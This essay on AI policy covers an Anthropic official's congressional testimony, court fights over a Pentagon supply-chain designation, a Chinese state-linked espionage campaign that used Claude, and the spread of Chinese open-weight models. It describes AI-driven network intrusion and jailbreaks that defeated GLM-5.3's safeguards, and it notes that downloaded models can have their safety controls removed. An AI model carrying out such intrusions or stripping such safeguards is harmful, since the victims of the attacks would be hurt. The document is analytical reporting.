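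### Two court rulings and an unfinished review

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results differ.

One law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national-security system. In late March, Lin provisionally blocked the measures that relied on that law. On 27 August she ruled that the designation under it was unlawful, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a proper hearing. Her ruling also covered several civilian agencies, including the Energy Department. She found that department's order to stop using Anthropic's products unlawful.

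The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this act on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted by Bot Mutiny). They answered the point about the lack of a remote off-switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

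That reply applies to every AI developer, since all of them train new models. Anthropic differed by refusing to sign the contract term. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. She read the act as aimed at deliberate subversion, which seems to fit its references to sabotage and malicious functions better.

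Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain unless the court reverses this ruling too.

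Because of the dispute, parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The designation has worried lawmakers too. CyberScoop reports that House members asked about its effects at a closed briefing in 2026, which Graham led for Anthropic with a colleague from the company's national-security policy team.

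NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the appeals ruling does not bind it, and after Lin's judgment the president's order is no longer a lawful reason for it to avoid Anthropic. But Lin left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic on lawful grounds. As of December 2026, the Energy Department does not appear to have published the outcome of its review, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced that the nuclear tests have resumed. Making CAISI permanent, as Graham wants, would not by itself restore the tests, because the nuclear secrets and the people cleared to use them are in the Energy Department. Congress would have to require NNSA to test models itself, or to work with CAISI on every frontier model regardless of the president's view of the developer.

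## The Chinese espionage campaign and the argument about competition with China

The nuclear tests looked for a danger before anyone had used Claude to cause it, but Graham went to Congress because Claude had actually been misused. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers, and it judged that the group was working for the Chinese state. In *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote that the incident showed what a capable state "can now accomplish using commercially available U.S. AI systems". Graham also saw it as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China.

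### What the attackers did

The group targeted about 30 organizations, including foreign governments and global companies, according to the statement the House Committee on Homeland Security printed. After a human operator picked a target, Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted any stolen information by its intelligence value. Most attempts failed, but a handful succeeded. Graham estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that one operator using it could match a team of ten.

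In one example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic has not explained how it counted tasks to reach 80 to 90%, so the figure is only a rough guide to the labour saved. It is also a poor guide to who was in control, because people chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen login details and decided what to take.

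Graham told Congress about other limits. Claude often invented results, such as login details that didn't work, and the operators had to check everything it reported. Claude used methods that security specialists already knew, mostly with free, standard tools, but the speed and scale were new. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the same hearing that Google had also found attackers using AI, in malware that uses AI models to write malicious code while it runs.

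An automated system at Anthropic flagged the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and staff investigated. Over the next ten days they banned accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. When Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham replied that the group had worked hard to hide. The delay mattered because Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams lasting access to some victims' systems, which banning its Claude accounts would not end.

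### The evidence for Chinese involvement

Graham expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. He cited technical evidence from the network the group used to reach Claude, and the similarity between its targets and those of earlier Chinese operations. The operators also worked Chinese business hours, broke for lunch, and took Chinese national holidays off.

The network evidence is probably the strongest, but Anthropic has not published it. Working hours are weaker evidence, because China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, and a careful impostor could keep Chinese hours. Graham's mention of holidays is puzzling, because the confirmed attacks and the bans seem to have fallen in September 2025, when China had no public holiday. He was presumably referring to other activity by the same group.

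In its public report, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving any grounds. The report also contained no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that outsiders could compare with the records of known hackers, and some security researchers complained about this at the time. Anthropic shared indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies. The attribution may well be right, but the public has to take most of it on trust.

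Some members of Congress claimed more than the evidence showed. Magaziner called the campaign an AI-powered attack "against our country", and Graham did not correct him. Neither Graham's statement nor the public report identifies an American victim, though some of the companies may have been American.

### From the campaign to chips

Graham's statement moves from this one case to a national policy in four steps:

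1. The attackers used Claude because American models were the best available.
2. American models were the best because export controls had kept China short of the chips needed to train equals.
3. Because the attackers had to use an American service, Anthropic could detect and stop them, and warn the US government.
4. If the United States relaxes the controls, China could train equal models without American safeguards and attack with those. In that case, Graham wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

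The claim about the attackers' choice is a reasonable guess about their motive. Graham wrote only that they "likely" chose Claude for its skill at coding and at working independently. He added that "many models available today could soon be able to conduct such an attack". If so, the attackers would soon not need an American service, regardless of export controls.

This exposes a gap in the argument, because Anthropic can watch a hacker only while the hacker uses Claude. A spy agency that wants to avoid being watched needs only a model that is good enough for the job and runs on its own machines. The United States could therefore stay ahead and still lose sight of the attacks. Representative Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, predicted in his opening remarks that attackers kept off American models would "find other ways to access this technology".

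### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were making highly capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026). Axios notes in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that users can download such a model, remove its safety controls and run it without any provider.

That month the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, five months after Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign. So within nine months of the campaign, anyone with enough hardware could privately run a model that was very likely better at hacking than the one the attackers had used. Graham was right to say "soon", but the unseen attacks he warned about had become possible while the United States was still in the lead.

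The leading American models were still clearly ahead on harder work. In government tests that summer, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a full exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to take control of a system. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. UK AISI nevertheless found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

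Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. The company had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of open weights for safety reasons.

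The delay was short. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Graham's team and Anthropic's policy staff, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a free rival with its own product, but the security firm Irregular also found the model unusually capable. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

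Each of these two Z.ai models appeared about four months after a Claude model with similar hacking ability. That gap gives defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

A head start for defenders is a better reason to protect the American lead than the hope of watching Chinese hackers at work, but it helps only if people install the patches. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified beside Graham, cited Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks. The median fix took 32 days, while attackers start exploiting well-known vulnerabilities on a large scale in a median of five days.

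The size of the lead also varies by task. For Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Graham's team had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit the vehicle on 20% of launches and Kimi K3's on 1.6%. When the models estimated where people lived from a week of their posts, the median error was 20 kilometres for the best Claude model and 26 for Kimi K3. A Chinese intelligence service would gain little from using Claude instead of Kimi K3 for that kind of work.

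Graham's warning is most persuasive when applied to a model that nobody outside China can examine. The same post quotes Amodei's fear of one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army". Western testers could not measure such a model, and defenders would not know in advance what it could do. Training one at the frontier would take many chips.

### How much the chip controls explain

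Graham told Congress that computing power, or compute, is "the single most important input" to powerful models. Anthropic defends this view most fully in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The paper cites an analysis of product plans which projects that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

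The 4% figure exaggerates the gap between the two countries' AI companies. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone. The paper describes smuggling, including a case where prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. American law restricts the sale of those chips but not their remote use. Still, the gap is probably large. Executives at leading Chinese labs say that a shortage of compute holds them back, and they have little reason to make American policy look effective.

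Anthropic believes the compute gap is widening, but Chinese models have stayed close behind in hacking. The company blames the loopholes and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale through fake accounts. The security firm Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though that remains an allegation, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

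If Anthropic is right, selling fewer chips to China will not protect the American lead unless American companies also stop others from copying their models through distillation. Distillation does need compute, as Anthropic replies, but by its own account the technique delivers near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost.

Chip controls also could not prevent another campaign the size of the one in 2025, because attacking 30 targets takes a tiny share of a large country's computing power. The controls can help by slowing the training of the strongest models and limiting how many attacks a state runs at once, but they help less than Graham's warning suggests.

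President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Magaziner invited any witness to defend the decision, and none did. Coates shared Magaziner's concern. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, asked Graham what access to advanced chips would do for China. Graham replied that Chinese labs with "similar amounts of compute" could train models as good at hacking as American ones, or better. He did not mention the H200 or criticise the president, and in his prepared statement he praised the administration's other steps on AI. But he also warned there against relaxing chip controls "at this juncture", which can only have meant decisions of this kind.

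Only large H200 sales would bring China closer to "similar amounts." Nobody at the hearing discussed how many chips Nvidia could sell or on what conditions, so the exchange did not establish how much harm the decision would do.

### The case against controls

Opponents argue that export controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers, revenue and practice. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that China still cannot make the most advanced chips or enough of the fast memory those chips need.

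That answer shows that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway, but the controls have very likely still raised demand for Chinese chips. The policy gains time now but creates a stronger competitor later. Graham thinks 2026 and 2027 are the critical years, and if he is right, the policy makes sense. It looks much worse if the competition lasts for decades.

Anthropic also stands to gain if Chinese developers are short of chips. They offer cheap or free alternatives to Claude, and a shortage makes it harder for them to improve their models and serve customers. In its paper, Anthropic openly worries about China winning world markets with low-cost AI. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell the chips. These commercial motives don't settle the question for either side, but they are a reason to look for estimates of China's compute from people who sell neither chips nor models.

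A third complaint is that the language of competition can make safety measures look like a handicap and agreement with Beijing look naive. Graham told Congress that "we are in a race", though he was speaking of attackers generally, and the company's paper calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic replies that a close contest tempts companies to skip safety tests, and that the United States can negotiate better if it is well ahead. It says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety.

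The reply has some merit, since companies with a comfortable lead can wait. But China's leaders are unlikely to welcome talks whose stated purpose is to use American superiority as leverage, and the United States needs their help with a problem that chip controls cannot solve. No American agency can recall a model once Z.ai has published it, and only Z.ai or the Chinese government can prevent its release.

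Beijing appears to see a danger too. In October two Chinese ministries proposed controls on exports of AI hacking tools, with a ban on generating malicious code and limits on searching for vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Such rules would do little to restrain China's own spies, but they could keep the strongest tools from criminals, a goal both governments share. The United States could make a narrow agreement on open-weight releases without giving up its chip controls.

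### What Graham puts first

Graham put testing first in both of his lists of requests to Congress, and included chip controls only in the written list, in third place. But at the hearing he had raised chips separately as "equally critical", and in his written answer to Representative James Walkinshaw, he called denying advanced compute to authoritarian states "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

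The two are consistent if testing comes first in time and chip controls matter most in the long run, but Graham did not explain the ranking. When asked what the Department of Homeland Security should do first with limited money, he instead chose channels for sharing intelligence. At the end of the hearing, he said the "fundamental issue" was giving defenders a permanent advantage. Of these answers, the last is the most convincing now that capable models are free to download.

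### Sharing intelligence and working with allies

Graham wants intelligence channels through which companies would report new patterns of attack, ideally before anyone uses them, and the government would identify the infrastructure that most needs protection. Anthropic already has similar agreements with other leading AI developers.

The government side seemed less developed, at least from Graham's perspective. At the hearing, he could not say which part of Homeland Security Anthropic had worked with, or what the department could see of such incidents. A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Hansen and Coates urged Congress to renew it, but Graham did not join that exchange.

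Sharing information about attacks remains useful when attackers run their own models, but the information has to come from outside the AI companies. An AI company cannot see an attack that uses a privately run copy of GLM-5.3. The victim still sees the intrusion, and its network provider may see the traffic. Channels that link only AI companies and the government would therefore miss a growing share of attacks, so they need to include hospitals, utilities and security firms.

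Graham also wants democratic allies involved, so that "everybody understands where we're at and what's coming down the pipeline". Representative Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed and said many smaller partner countries were "wholly unprepared". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

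British and American testers have since examined the same Chinese models, including Kimi K3. They didn't need an agreement with the developer because they could download the weights. Cooperation on American models is more fragile because a US export directive in June cut off allied users of Anthropic's newest models along with everyone else.

In private meetings, such as Graham's closed briefing of House members in spring 2026, a company can describe attacks it cannot safely discuss in public. Members also asked about the Pentagon's designation, which treated Anthropic as a threat to the country while the company was briefing Congress on such threats and seeking closer ties with the government.
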